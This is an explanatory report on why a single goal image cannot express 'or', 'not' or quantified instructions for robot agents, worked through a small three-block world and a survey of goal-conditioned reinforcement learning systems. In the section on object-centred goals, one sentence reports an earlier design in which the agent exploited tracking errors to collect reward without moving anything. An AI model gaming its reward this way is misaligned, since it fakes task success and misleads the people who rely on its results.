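# Why a single goal image cannot express conjunctions, disjunctions, negations or quantified properties

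## What a goal image is and how an agent uses it

A goal image is a picture that shows an agent the outcome it should produce. The agent is usually a robot arm with a camera, and the picture is usually a photograph from that same camera, showing, for example, a cup on a shelf or a closed drawer. The agent acts until its camera view resembles the picture. Roboticists have used goal images since the 2010s as an alternative to programming a success detector or instructing the robot in words.

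A photograph shows one arrangement of the world, but many ordinary instructions can be satisfied by several. "Any red block in the bin" doesn't specify which red block, "drawer closed or empty" allows either outcome, and "nothing on the table" doesn't specify where the objects should go instead. Whether an image can express instructions like these depends on how the agent uses it.

### States, policies and goals

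The terms used here come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning where an agent learns by trial and error which actions work best. A state is a complete arrangement of the world at one moment. An observation is what reaches the agent's sensors, typically a camera frame. A block inside a closed drawer is part of the state but missing from the observation. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its next action, and the reward is a number that scores each step. Training searches for the policy that collects the most reward over time. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, outlines an agent that computes its own reward by comparing its internal state with an internal goal, which is close to what an agent with a goal image does.

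In the simplest set-up, the reward function never changes and the policy learns one task. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains one policy that takes the goal as an extra input, so it can push a box to the left or right edge of a table depending on the goal. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) defines goals very broadly. Each goal g has a test f_g that returns 1 for states that satisfy the goal and 0 for all others, and the agent has to reach any state where f_g(s) = 1. The reward is −1 for every step on which the test fails and 0 otherwise. Requiring one exact state is a special case. In another example, the state is a point on a plane, and the goal fixes its x-coordinate and leaves y free.

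A goal in this framework picks out a set of states, the goal set, which can be large. For example, f_g can be "any red block in the bin". The restriction comes from specifying the goal as an image, because some rule must then turn the image into a test. Usually, a state passes the test if it resembles the image.

### From photograph to action

Before an agent can pursue a goal image, someone has to make the image, which normally means physically producing the outcome it shows. RoboJEPA is a robot-planning system from Meta's FAIR laboratory. To make goal images for its trials on a real arm, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026, *RoboJEPA*) ran the robot through a predefined motion, placed the object by hand where the gripper could hold it, and recorded the frame.

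An encoder, usually a neural network, then turns the photograph and the current camera view each into a list of numbers. The agent treats the distance between the two lists as its distance from the goal. Comparing raw pixels would be simpler, but two nearly identical arrangements can differ in many pixels. In *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, Nair, Pong and colleagues tried both methods on a simulated puck-pushing task, and the agent learned faster from distances between encodings.

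An agent can use that distance in two ways. In reinforcement learning it becomes the reward, r(s, g) = −‖e(s) − e(g)‖, where e is the encoder, and the policy improves through practice. The alternative is to plan with a world model, a network that predicts how the encoding will change if the robot takes a given action:

1. The planner samples many candidate action sequences and predicts where each would end.
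2. It keeps the few whose predicted endings lie nearest to the encoded goal image, samples new candidates around those, and repeats this several times (the cross-entropy method).
3. The robot carries out the first action of the winning sequence, takes a new frame, and the planner starts again.

*Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) writes out the distance for I-JEPA, an encoder that describes an image as 256 patches with 1,280 numbers each. The basic cost is the average squared difference over all 327,680 numbers. A patch showing the block the user cares about has the same weight in that average as a patch showing another block or bare table. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) describes a planner of the same general design and notes that the search ranks candidate plans by this cost alone. What the user meant by the photograph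 can therefore influence the robot only through that one number.

### Why pictures became popular

The main alternative to a goal image used to be a hand-written reward, which is laborious to design. Andrychowicz and colleagues mention a brick-stacking project whose cost function had five fairly complicated terms, each of which had to be carefully weighted. A goal image replaces that function with a photograph and needs no object detector or table of coordinates. It also handles varying numbers of objects better than a fixed list of positions does, because an image has the same number of pixels however many objects are in view. Nair and colleagues trained an agent on scenes with two pucks, then tested it on scenes with zero, one or two, and performance did not drop.

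The other attraction of goal images is that hindsight relabelling makes training data easy to produce. Andrychowicz and colleagues explain the technique with a hockey player who shoots and misses the net on the right. The player learns very little from the shot as an attempt to score. But the same movements would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so the learner can store the attempt a second time, with the place where the puck went as its goal, and count it as a success.

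Relabelling can help a lot. In one of their toy problems, the state is a row of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the agent gets no positive feedback until the whole row matches a target. A standard learning algorithm solved this only up to n = 13, but with relabelling it solved it up to n = 50. *GCHR* (2025) still uses relabelling as the starting point for a newer training method.

Relabelling requires only an easy way to find, for any state the agent reaches, a goal that the state satisfies. Goal images meet this requirement automatically, because the last frame of any attempt, even a failed one, shows an outcome that the attempt achieved. If the goals were sentences, a person or another model would have to judge which sentences are true of the final scene. The drawback of goal images is that the agent practises only one kind of goal, "get to this frame".

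### From imagined goals to world-model planners

Before 2018, some planners that predict future video frames already accepted goal images. That year, Nair and colleagues presented a policy that they claimed was new because it took a single goal image as its target, learned from reward alone without predicting frames, and learned fast enough to train on a physical robot with no access to the true positions of objects.

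Their encoder was a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image into a short list of numbers and to rebuild the image from that list. It can also generate new lists that correspond to plausible scenes. The robot practised on these as imagined goals, so nobody had to supply photographs during training. When the system relabelled old attempts, half of the new goals came from this generator and half from later frames of the same attempt. A real arm learned to reach for positions in about an hour. After roughly 25,000 steps of pushing practice, it left a puck an average of 4.5 cm from the target over 15 trials, compared with 14.9 cm for hindsight relabelling on raw pixels.

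Nair and colleagues used the set of possible observations as the set of possible goals. They called this choice "fully general" because it applies to any task, but I would read that claim narrowly.

A camera can photograph any arrangement that a robot can reach, so every individual outcome has a picture, but this does not mean that every instruction has one.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a planner built on an encoder trained on more than a million hours of internet video. Its developers froze the encoder and trained a world model on about 62 hours of robot footage, with no labels for task, reward or success. They then tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the footage. It reached target positions in every trial. In ten trials per task in each laboratory, it grasped a cup 65% of the time and a box 25% of the time, and it completed pick-and-place 80% of the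 time with the cup and 65% with the box. For pick-and-place, the robot received three goal images in sequence, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place.

RoboJEPA, from October 2026, drops the intermediate images. Zholus and colleagues trained world models of up to 8 billion parameters on data from 12 kinds of robot and gave each model a single photograph of the final state. The largest model succeeded in 67% of grasping trials, 50% of lifting trials and 27% of pick-and-place trials. The paper lists the lack of text input as a limitation, and *V-JEPA 2* also acknowledges that language may be a more natural way to state goals outside the laboratory.

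These planners fail partly because the goal is too far ahead in time. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) reports that a world model gives useful guidance only when the target lies close to the end of the trajectory it imagines. *PILOT* (Liu, Cui and Desingh, 2026) reports that planning directly towards the final image had a 0.0% success rate on four longer tasks with a real robot arm. A system that added intermediate images, generated from a language instruction, and a trained policy to propose actions succeeded 68.8% of the time. A better planner could fix these failures to reach the goal, but the goal would still be a single image.

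### Three blocks, a bin and a drawer

A small example world lets us check exactly what a picture conveys. It contains two red blocks, numbered 1 and 2, and one blue block. Each block is in the bin, in the drawer or on the table, and the drawer is open or closed, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 states.

Each of the three instructions is a property, a condition that is true or false of every state. "Any red block in the bin" means at least one of the two, and both will do. "Drawer closed or empty" is also true when the drawer is closed and empty. "Nothing on the table" means that none of the three blocks is there. Four of the 54 states show how the instructions come apart:

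| Red 1 | Red 2 | Blue | Drawer | Any red block in the bin | Drawer closed or empty | Nothing on the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bin | table | drawer | open | true | false | false |
| table | bin | table | closed | true | true | false |
| drawer | drawer | bin | open | false | false | true |
| bin | bin | bin | open | true | true | true |

The top two rows both satisfy "any red block in the bin", but they differ in the positions of every block and the drawer. A person who wants a red block in the bin could photograph either scene. To take the photograph, though, they have to put the blue block somewhere and leave the drawer open or closed, and the image records those choices too. Engineers face the same problem when they start from a stated target, such as a position for one object, and need an encoding to plan towards. *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026) explains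 that the target cannot determine the encoding, because the encoder takes in the whole scene and the target fixes only a few coordinates. The planner in that work takes most of the missing information from the current view.

The small world is simplified in ways that favor goal images. It has no robot arm, no lighting, and no exact positions within the bin or on the table. The numbers on the two red blocks are visible in a photograph, as are the contents of the bin and, when it is open, the drawer. The agent also knows that there are exactly three blocks, so any block out of sight must be in the closed drawer. In a real kitchen, a photograph of a closed drawer is consistent with both a full drawer and an empty one, but here every photograph corresponds to exactly one of the 54 states. Hidden objects therefore can't be the reason an instruction fails to fit into a picture.

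## Which states count as matching the picture

To decide when it has succeeded, an agent with a goal image usually combines the distance between encodings with a cut-off. A state s counts as success if the encoder e places the camera's view of it no further from the goal image g than a tolerance ε. All the states that pass make up the goal set of the picture:

G(g, ε) = { s : ‖e(view of s) − e(g)‖ ≤ ε }

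A picture expresses an instruction exactly when its goal set contains all the states in which the instruction is true and no others. If the set leaves out some of these states, the agent will reject outcomes the user would have accepted. If it includes states in which the instruction is false, the agent may stop before it has done the job.

### Points, sets and constraints

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, survey agents that set their own goals. They describe a goal as a set of constraints on one or more states, together with a function that measures progress. They give image goals as an example of the strictest constraints, which fix a single point in the space of states. A target position in a maze fixes only a few coordinates. Goals expressed in language can be looser still, as in their example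 "find a red object or a wooden one", which has the same form as "drawer closed or empty".

The survey also sorts goals by how the agent scores itself. When the goal is an image or target coordinates, the agent can use its distance from the goal. Other goals, such as "grow any blue object" or "sort objects by size", don't correspond to any list of target features, so the agent needs a classifier that takes a state and returns yes or no. One system in the survey still uses distances by training a generator to turn a sentence into a concrete target that satisfies it. Each target is one of many acceptable outcomes.

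*Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of an Adversary* (Purves, Liò and Cangea, 2022) uses both kinds of goal. In the bit-flipping problem from the hindsight relabelling work, every goal is a target state that the agent must match exactly. In CLEVR-Robot, a simulated tabletop where the agent pushes objects around, a goal is a question about the scene, and the agent succeeds when the answer is yes. The answer to one question can be yes for thousands of scenes. The paper's own environment combines the two kinds of goal. A low-level agent learns to reach a particular location to within 0.1 units, and a higher-level agent uses that skill to make the answers yes.

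Andrychowicz and colleagues used the general definition of a goal as a set of states, which is still standard. Yalcinkaya, Lauffer and colleagues adopt it in *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier add a threshold δ for continuous spaces in *Stein Variational Goal Generation for adaptive Exploration in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2023), where the agent succeeds when it comes within δ of a member of the set. A goal image is the special case in which the set has one member and δ is the tolerance for matching it.

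Some theorists deliberately define each goal as a single state. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) needs a set of goals that a person might have, but a hand-picked set can distort the results because some goals are much broader than others or come in many more variants. One remedy it considers is to make every possible state a goal and allow no others, which also simplifies the calculation. That seems reasonable for measuring what a person could bring about, but it suits instructions less well because people rarely care about every detail of the outcome.

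### Fifty-four pictures and 2^54 properties

The small world with three blocks, a bin and a drawer shows how limiting this restriction is. The counts below are original to this report, and readers can check them by listing the 54 states.

With a tolerance of zero, each picture's goal set contains only the state it shows, so the 54 pictures give 54 goal sets. A property can be true or false of each state independently, so there are 2^54 properties, or about 1.8 × 10^16, and single pictures can express only 54 of them.

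The argument doesn't depend on how the agent measures distance. Any fixed rule for reading pictures assigns one goal set to each picture, so 54 pictures yield at most 54 sets. In general, a world with N distinguishable states has N pictures and 2^N properties. Adding a fourth block would triple the number of pictures to 162 and raise the number of properties from 2^54 to 2^162.

An obvious objection is that almost all of these properties are arbitrary lists of states that nobody would ever ask for. This is true, and it means that the count alone doesn't show that pictures miss anything useful. But the three instructions from the start are useful, and each has many more states than one:

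- "Any red block in the bin" is true in 30 states. The two red blocks have 3 × 3 = 9 arrangements, and 4 of these leave both blocks outside the bin. That leaves 5, and the blue block and the drawer are free, so the total is 5 × 3 × 2.
- "Drawer closed or empty" is true in 35 states. The drawer is closed in 27 states and empty in 16. In 8 states it is both, and these must count only once, so the total is 27 + 16 − 8.
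- "Nothing on the table" is true in 16 states, because each block has two places left and the drawer has two positions.

*Exception-Based Knowledge Updates* (2017) defines the standard logical terms for the mismatch. The models of a knowledge base are the situations in which all its statements are true. A knowledge base is complete if it has exactly one model. One knowledge base entails another if every model of the first is also a model of the second, and the two are equivalent if they have the same models.

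In these terms an exact photograph is complete. A photograph of all three blocks in the bin with the drawer closed entails all three instructions but is equivalent to none of them. An agent that copies this scene perfectly will therefore have done what the user wanted, whichever of the three they had in mind. But if red block 2 is stuck under something heavy, the agent can't copy the scene, and it will keep failing at "any red block in the bin" even though putting red block 1 in the bin would be enough.

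The agent also cannot work backwards from the photograph to the instruction, because exactly half of all properties, 2^53 of them, are true of any given state. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes the same problem for someone watching a mouse run towards a piece of cheese. The mouse may want that piece, any piece, only the protein in it, or relief from hunger. The paper also raises the general problem of distinguishing a goal described by n propositions from one described by those n and one more. For example, a photograph of three blocks in the bin with the drawer closed fits "any red block in the bin" and "any red block in the bin, with the drawer closed" equally well.

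### What a wider tolerance accepts

If an exact match is too strict, the natural fix is to also accept states that are close to the picture. A state in the small world has four attributes: the places of the three blocks and the position of the drawer. Its distance from the picture can be the number of attributes that differ.

This distance resembles a scoring rule that Batra, Chang and colleagues propose in *Rearrangement* (2020) for robots that have to bring a room or a table into a specified state. They test each object against its own threshold and report the percentage that pass. They prefer this to averaging the errors, because one object far from its target can ruin an average. The thresholds differ by object, since a book may be fine anywhere on a table while a flower has to go into a narrow vase. These thresholds act as a mask, an extra instruction about which parts of the picture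 matter, and can't be read off the picture itself.

A tolerance of 1 accepts 8 states: the one in the picture, six in which one block is somewhere else, and one in which only the drawer differs. Tolerances of 2, 3 and 4 accept 26, 46 and all 54 states. The goal sets for the three instructions contain 30, 35 and 16 states, so no combination of picture and tolerance produces any of them. Each of the 54 pictures gives a different goal set at each tolerance from 0 to 3, and all of them give the same set at 4, so there are 4 × 54 + 1 = 217 distinct sets.

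An approximate match might be good enough. The best photograph for all three instructions shows every block in the bin and the drawer closed. At each tolerance, at least as many correct states match it as match any other picture.

| Tolerance | States accepted | Any red block in the bin | Drawer closed or empty | Nothing on the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 right, 0 wrong | 1 right, 0 wrong | 1 right, 0 wrong |
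| 1 | 8 | 8 right, 0 wrong | 8 right, 0 wrong | 5 right, 3 wrong |
| 2 | 26 | 22 right, 4 wrong | 23 right, 3 wrong | 11 right, 15 wrong |
| 3 | 46 | 30 right, 16 wrong | 34 right, 12 wrong | 15 right, 31 wrong |
| 4 | 54 | 30 right, 24 wrong | 35 right, 19 wrong | 16 right, 38 wrong |

A tolerance of 1 works fairly well for the first two instructions. The agent never accepts a failure, but it still rejects 22 of the 30 good states for the red blocks and 27 of the 35 for the drawer. It needs a tolerance of 3 to accept all 30 states with a red block in the bin, and then about a third of the states it accepts are wrong.

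Matching with a tolerance works much worse for the goal "nothing on the table". Moving a block from the bin to the drawer changes one attribute, and so does moving it from the bin to the table, but only the second move violates the goal. Any tolerance above zero therefore accepts some states that violate the goal, and from 2 upwards these outnumber the accepted states that satisfy it.

The table also shows a more basic problem, which is that three users with different instructions could all reasonably take this photograph, and at any given tolerance the agent would pursue the same goal set for each of them. A different encoder would group the states differently, but the number of sets would still be small. Widening the tolerance can only add states to a picture's goal set, so under any single encoder one picture yields at most 54 sets, and 54 pictures together yield at most 2,863 distinct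 sets.

### What the camera cannot see

Unlike the photographs of the small world used so far, real photographs often match several states. Batra and colleagues note that when some objects are out of view, a goal image is compatible with several placements of them. They add that it may be hard to specify with a goal image that one object should go inside another.

The small world can show both effects if the bin has high, opaque sides. A block that isn't in view must be in the bin if the drawer is open, but could be in either place if the drawer is closed. A picture with a closed drawer and k missing blocks therefore fits 2^k states, so a photograph of a bare table and a closed drawer, with all three blocks missing, now fits 8. *Belief Change based on Knowledge Measures* (2024) gives the same 2^k count for a description of a world that leaves k yes-or-no facts open.

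At zero tolerance, that photograph expresses "drawer closed and nothing on the table" exactly, which is a sensible instruction. But there are now fewer different pictures, because some states look alike. There are 27 pictures with the drawer open and 8 with it closed, 35 in total. Each state produces only one picture, so the 35 sets of matching states can't overlap, whereas useful instructions often do. None of the sets has more than 8 states, which rules out all three of the original instructions. The user can also no longer ask for a red block in the bin with the drawer closed, since the photograph looks the same if the block is in the drawer.

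The camera's position and the shape of the furniture determine which details the image leaves unspecified, whatever the user wants. Batra and colleagues suggest that an experimenter could choose the camera position strategically, but their aim is to remove the ambiguity.

They also warn that language is typically underspecified, because several states can fulfil one sentence, and that evaluators need to be careful about this. The warning is fair, but underspecified sentences and underspecified images are very different for the person giving the instruction. Someone who says "any red block in the bin" doesn't mention the blue block because they don't care where it goes, but someone who photographs a closed drawer may care a great deal about what is inside.

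### Copying after the task is done

A tolerance turns distance into a yes-or-no test. Many agents never apply a tolerance during training or planning and instead try to minimize the distance. The distance then ranks all the states, with an exact copy of the picture at the top.

Suppose the user wants any red block in the bin and supplies the photograph with every block in the bin and the drawer closed. The robot starts with everything on the table and the drawer open, at distance 4. It puts one red block in the bin, which reduces the distance to 3 and completes the task. But the reward still rises by one point for each of the other two blocks put in the bin and one for closing the drawer, so the robot does those things too, although the user didn't ask for them.

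The extra work might be merely wasteful, but the ranking can also put failure above success. Suppose the photograph shows red block 1 in the bin, the other two blocks on the table and the drawer open. Here are two scenes that the robot might reach:

- All three blocks are on the table and the drawer is open. This differs from the picture in one attribute, and the instruction is false.
- Red block 2 is in the bin, red block 1 is on the table, the blue block is in the drawer, and the drawer is closed. This differs in all four attributes, and the instruction is true.

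The agent ranks the failure well above the success. Changing the tolerance can't help, because a tolerance wide enough to accept the second scene accepts every state. A learned encoder can make the distortion larger. When the cost function averages over image patches, a drawer front that fills a quarter of the frame may affect the result far more than a small red block.

Batra and colleagues worry about what robots do to the rest of a scene, so they require a "do no harm" test in addition to the main score. A simple version checks that no object outside the task has moved. This test compares the final scene with the starting scene, so it can conflict with a goal-image criterion, which compares the final scene with the photograph. If the blue block was in the bin when the user took the photograph but is on the table when the agent starts, the agent has to move it to match the picture, and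 moving it fails the test. To resolve the conflict, the agent would have to know that the blue block is outside the task, which it can't learn from the photograph.

### Pictures among other languages for goals

Researchers also study what other ways of stating goals can and cannot express. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, propose treating goals as linguists treat sentences, by separating form from meaning. The expressiveness of a goal language is then the range of meanings its expressions can capture. In their main example, the forms are reward functions and the meanings are preferences between policies. For goal images, the form is the picture, the meaning is the goal set, and a reading connects the two.

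Abel and Ho also hold that goals are compositional. "Run the Boston marathon" and "avoid injury" combine into "run the Boston marathon without getting injured", whose meaning depends systematically on the meanings of its parts. Pictures have no such grammar. A photograph with red block 1 in the bin and another with red block 2 there don't combine into a third that means "either". Abel and Ho mention an algebra that applies "and", "or" and "not" to goals, but it works on reward functions. Their table of goal languages, which they describe as non-exhaustive, includes several kinds of reward, first-order logic, temporal logic and reward-producing programs, but not images.

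A reward that depends only on the current state can express all three instructions, because it can be 1 inside any chosen set of states and 0 outside it. Sets of states and rewards can both express more than a single picture, but neither can express everything. Abel and Ho report a 2021 theorem about dividing policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. In any finite environment, there is at least one such division that no current-state reward can reproduce by giving every acceptable policy a higher value than every unacceptable one. Yalcinkaya and colleagues point out that sets of states don't naturally describe tasks that unfold over time, such as opening a yellow door after a purple one.

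Researchers in knowledge representation studied a similar limit in the 1980s. In 1986 Hector Levesque analysed what he called vivid knowledge bases. Etherington, Borgida and colleagues, in *Vivid Knowledge and Tractable Reasoning*, describe a vivid knowledge base as one whose symbols correspond one-to-one to objects in the world, and whose connections between symbols correspond to relationships between those objects. In an example they repeat from Levesque, "Dan drank 7 ounces of gin" and "Jack drank 6 ounces of gin" are vivid. "Jack and Dan together polished off 13 ounces" and "Dan had one more 1-ounce drink than Jack" are not, although together they imply the same amounts. They observe that vivid form suits the kind of information found in pictures, but that their vivid knowledge base can't explicitly represent disjunction, negation or any form of incompleteness.

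People accept this restriction because it makes reasoning fast. With a vivid knowledge base, answering a simple question takes one lookup. Lecture slides by Brachman and Levesque (2005) list the kinds of statement that prevent this. The statement "a or b has property P" leaves open which one does, "something has property P" leaves open even more possibilities, and "c is not 3" amounts to a long list of alternatives. A reasoner has to cover every case, so languages built for efficient reasoning exclude such statements. The three instructions have the same forms. For example, "nothing on the table" means that each block is in the bin or in the drawer. A goal image makes the agent's task simpler in a similar way, because the agent has only one target to compare with its camera view.

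The parallel is imperfect because a disjunction in a knowledge base reflects ignorance. The world it describes is in one state, and more information would remove the disjunction. A user who asks for "drawer closed or empty" isn't missing information about which they want, and would accept either.

Etherington and colleagues store some disjunctions by replacing them with something vaguer. If Joe is 52 or 53, the system records that he is in his early fifties. If he is a teacher or a professor, it records that he is an instructor. This loses nothing when the hierarchy has a category that covers exactly the stated alternatives. Otherwise the system has to use a broader one, and if Joe is a lawyer or a shark, it may only be able to record that he is a thing. Widening the tolerance around a goal image is the same kind of substitution, but the available categories fit poorly. In the 54-state world,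 the smallest goal set that covers every way of having a red block in the bin has 46 states. For "drawer closed or empty" and for "nothing on the table", the smallest goal set contains all 54.

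## Conjunctions: stating two conditions and nothing else

Goal images express conjunctions better than the other logical operations, because a photograph always shows several conditions holding together. Suppose the user wants red block 1 in the bin and the drawer closed. Any photograph of such a scene shows both conditions, but it also fixes the positions of red block 2 and the blue block, so it specifies four conditions instead of two.

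In the small world, the instruction is true in 9 states, because red block 2 and the blue block can each be in any of three places. An exact picture accepts 1 of the 9. With a tolerance of 1, it accepts 5 of them plus 3 states that break one of the two conditions. With a tolerance of 2, it accepts all 9 plus 17 states where the instruction is false.

Adding a condition to a conjunction can shrink the set of states that satisfy it but never enlarge it. A goal image is a conjunction with one condition for every visible attribute, while most instructions state only a few conditions. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) object to goal images for this reason in *CrayonRobo*. They grant that a goal image gives an accurate target, but say it often also contains background and objects irrelevant to the task. The robot's own arm is usually in the image too, and in experiments with a system called LOReL, the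 robot copied the arm's position.

### Two pictures don't make an "and"

If one picture contains too many conditions, the user might try supplying two, one for each condition they want. Picture 1, meant to specify the block's position, shows red block 1 in the bin with the drawer open. Picture 2, meant to specify the drawer's state, shows red block 1 on the table with the drawer closed. The other two blocks are on the table in both pictures.

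No state matches both pictures exactly, since the block can't be in two places. The agent could instead minimize the sum of its distances from the two pictures. The pictures differ in two attributes, so the sum never falls below 2, and four states reach that minimum. Red block 2 and the blue block are on the table in all of them:

| Red 1 | Drawer | Distance from picture 1 | Distance from picture 2 | Red block 1 in the bin | Drawer closed |
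|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bin | open | 0 | 2 | true | false |
| table | closed | 2 | 0 | false | true |
| bin | closed | 1 | 1 | true | true |
| table | open | 1 | 1 | false | false |

Only the third row matches what the user wants, but the agent has no reason to prefer it. If the robot starts with everything on the table and the drawer open, it is already in the fourth row and can't improve its score, so it will do nothing.

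Other ways of combining the distances don't help much. Squaring them before adding gives the first two rows a score of 4 and the last two a score of 2, so the last two are still tied. Accepting only states within a distance of 1 from both pictures leaves the last two rows, one of which meets both conditions and the other neither.

No formula can break this tie for every user. Another user who wants red block 1 on the table and the drawer open could supply the same two pictures in the same order, using picture 1 for the drawer and picture 2 for the block. A fixed rule for combining the pictures gives both users the same goal set, so it fails at least one of them. The users could agree with the agent beforehand that the first picture is always about the block, but that agreement adds information that isn't in either picture.

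### Masks and partial goals

A mask adds the missing information about which attributes of each picture matter. It fixes those attributes at the values shown and leaves the rest free. If the mask for picture 1 fixes only the position of red block 1, the goal set has 18 states. If the mask for picture 2 fixes only the drawer, the goal set has 27. The user would accept exactly the 9 states that are in both sets.

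With a mask, one picture is also enough. The user photographs red block 1 in the bin with the drawer closed and uses the mask to leave the positions of the other two blocks unconstrained. All nine photographs that fit this description now give the same goal set, so the blue block's position in the photograph no longer matters.

Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius (2020) write the idea as a formula in *Self-supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-centric Representations*. They observe that people often care about only part of a state, such as one object's position. Someone then has to provide a mapping m from the full state to the part that matters, and the reward becomes r(s) = −‖m(s) − g‖. The earlier example of a point on a plane, where the goal fixes x and leaves y free, has this form.

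In the small world, a mask allows four options for each block (bin, drawer, table or free) and three for the drawer (open, closed or free), which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 192 possible goal sets. These are exactly the partial goals of classical planning, an older branch of AI in which a program searches for a sequence of actions using a symbolic description of the world. A partial goal lists the variables that matter and their required values, and leaves the others free.

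The earlier limit of 54 sets applied when the agent received only one of the 54 pictures. The agent now also receives one of 16 masks, which makes 54 × 16 = 864 possible pairs. Many pairs give the same set, leaving 192 distinct sets.

Masks still cover very few of the 2^54 properties. If a mask frees k blocks, the goal set has 3^k states when the drawer is fixed and twice as many when it is free, so the possible sizes are 1, 2, 3, 6, 9, 18, 27 and 54. The goal sets of the three instructions from the start all have other sizes, so no mask can express any of them. Masks can, however, express every conjunction of the form "this object here and that object there".

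### Who supplies the mask

An engineer could permanently build in one mask that makes the agent ignore red block 2 and the blue block. Any suitable photograph would then express "red block 1 in the bin and the drawer closed" exactly. But the 54 photographs would give only 6 different goal sets, and none could specify a goal for the blue block. A general-purpose robot therefore needs a new mask for each instruction.

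Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues (2021) write in *DisCo RL* that people usually design a goal space by hand that leaves out some state variables. For example, the goal may give only one object's desired location. They point out that this takes manual effort and insight from the user, and becomes very difficult when the state is an image.

Leaving the blue block's position unspecified is harder with images because each pixel belongs to a place in the frame, not to an object. If the state is a list of coordinates, deleting the blue block's entry is enough. With an image, the mask has to cover the blue block both in the goal photograph and wherever it appears in the current camera view. The second region moves as the robot works, and it may overlap the part of the frame where red block 1 should end up.

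An encoder that compresses the whole image into one list of numbers doesn't solve this. Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius warn that the descriptions of several objects can overlap in such a list, so there may be no entry that describes only the blue block. In *Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels*, Haramati, Daniel and Tamar (2024) add that designers typically don't know in advance which attributes exist or which are relevant. For instance, an object's color may matter only if the goal depends on it.

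Several recent systems therefore get the mask from a source other than the goal image. *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that receives a new black-and-white mask of the target object with every camera frame, so the mask can follow a moving object. The system locates the object using the simulator's record of positions, a pretrained object detector, or a color filter.

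*Versatile and Generalizable Manipulation via Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Grounded Object Detection* (2025) compares such masks with two other ways of indicating an object: a generic picture of it, and a list of eight entries with a 1 for the chosen object. In one version, the masks come from Grounding DINO, a detector that locates whatever a text phrase describes. The user then specifies the object in words, and the image is used only to find it. The masks also identify an object without giving its destination, so they specify only half of a partial goal.

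Li and colleagues ask the user to draw colored marks on the image to show where the gripper should touch the object, how the gripper should be oriented and which way it should move afterwards. In an automatic version, a detector finds the object and the language model GPT-4 chooses the directions from 32 candidate lines. In both versions, a person or a language model has to decide what in the image is relevant.

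### Goals made of objects

If an encoder described each object separately, masking an object would again mean deleting its entry. SMORL, the system that Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius built in 2020, was an early attempt at this with camera images. It works as follows:

1. An encoder called SCALOR learns from footage of the robot moving at random. It splits each frame into objects and describes the appearance and the position of each one separately.
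2. To set itself a practice goal, the agent takes the appearance of one object in the scene and draws a new position for it at random.
3. At every step, the system finds the object that looks most like the one in the goal. The reward is minus the distance between that object's position and the target. If no object looks similar enough, the agent receives a fixed penalty.
4. At test time, the user supplies an ordinary goal image. SCALOR splits it into one subgoal per object, and the agent cycles through the subgoals until it has achieved them all.

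Step 3 matches objects by appearance. An earlier design tracked them from frame to frame, but the agent learned to exploit tracking errors to earn reward without changing anything on the table.

During practice, SMORL uses partial goals that each fix one object's position and leave everything else free. In step 4, however, the agent pursues the position of every object in the goal image, one at a time. Given a photograph of red block 1 in the bin with the drawer closed, it would also copy the positions of red block 2 and the blue block. To match the user's intended instruction, someone would have to delete those two subgoals, and the photograph doesn't show which ones to delete.

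Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius wanted to make learning easier, and they tested SMORL on a simulated arm that pushes small pucks around a table. When the agents received exact coordinates, a standard algorithm that had to bring all the pucks to their targets together did about as well as SMORL with two pucks. With three or four, SMORL could still rearrange the pucks, but the standard algorithm could not rearrange any. This suggests that a long conjunction is hard to learn as a single target, even for an agent that is given the exact position of every object. With camera images and one or two pucks, SMORL beat the imagined-goals method of Nair and colleagues on the rearranging task, but it did significantly worse than the standard algorithm did with exact coordinates.

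SMORL assumes that the agent can achieve its subgoals independently. Zadaianchuk, Martius and Yang (2021) point out in *Self-supervised Reinforcement Learning with Independently Controllable Subgoals* that achieving one subgoal can undo another, as when moving one object in a stack shifts the rest. Their system, SRICS, first learns a graph of which objects affect which. It then adds a reward term that is highest when the target object moves and the others stay still, except for anything the robot needs to move the target, such as its own arm. At test time, it orders the subgoals by their place in the graph and leaves the arm until last. The arm has its own subgoal because it too is visible in the goal image.

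SRICS exposes an ambiguity in "these two conditions and nothing else". If the user doesn't care what happens to the other blocks, all 9 states are acceptable and a mask expresses the instruction. If the user wants the robot to leave them alone, only one of the 9 is acceptable, and a photograph taken beforehand can't show which, because that depends on where those blocks were when the robot started. The extra term in SRICS, like the "do no harm" test of Batra and colleagues, doesn't refer to the goal image, so it can reward leaving things alone wherever they are.

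Later object-centered systems have mostly kept the whole image as the goal. *Discrete Factorial Representations as an Abstraction for Goal Conditioned RL* (Islam, Zang and colleagues, 2022) turns the goal image and the current view into lists of discrete factors, and 16 factors worked best. The reward is the fraction of factors that match, which is very close to counting matching attributes in the small world. Every factor has the same weight, whether or not the user cares about it.

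Haramati, Daniel and Tamar use a reward based on the average distance between each object in one image and the nearest object in the other. Unlike SMORL's agent, theirs also accounts for how objects interact. After training with 3 objects, it performed well on tasks with up to 6 and on some with more than 10.

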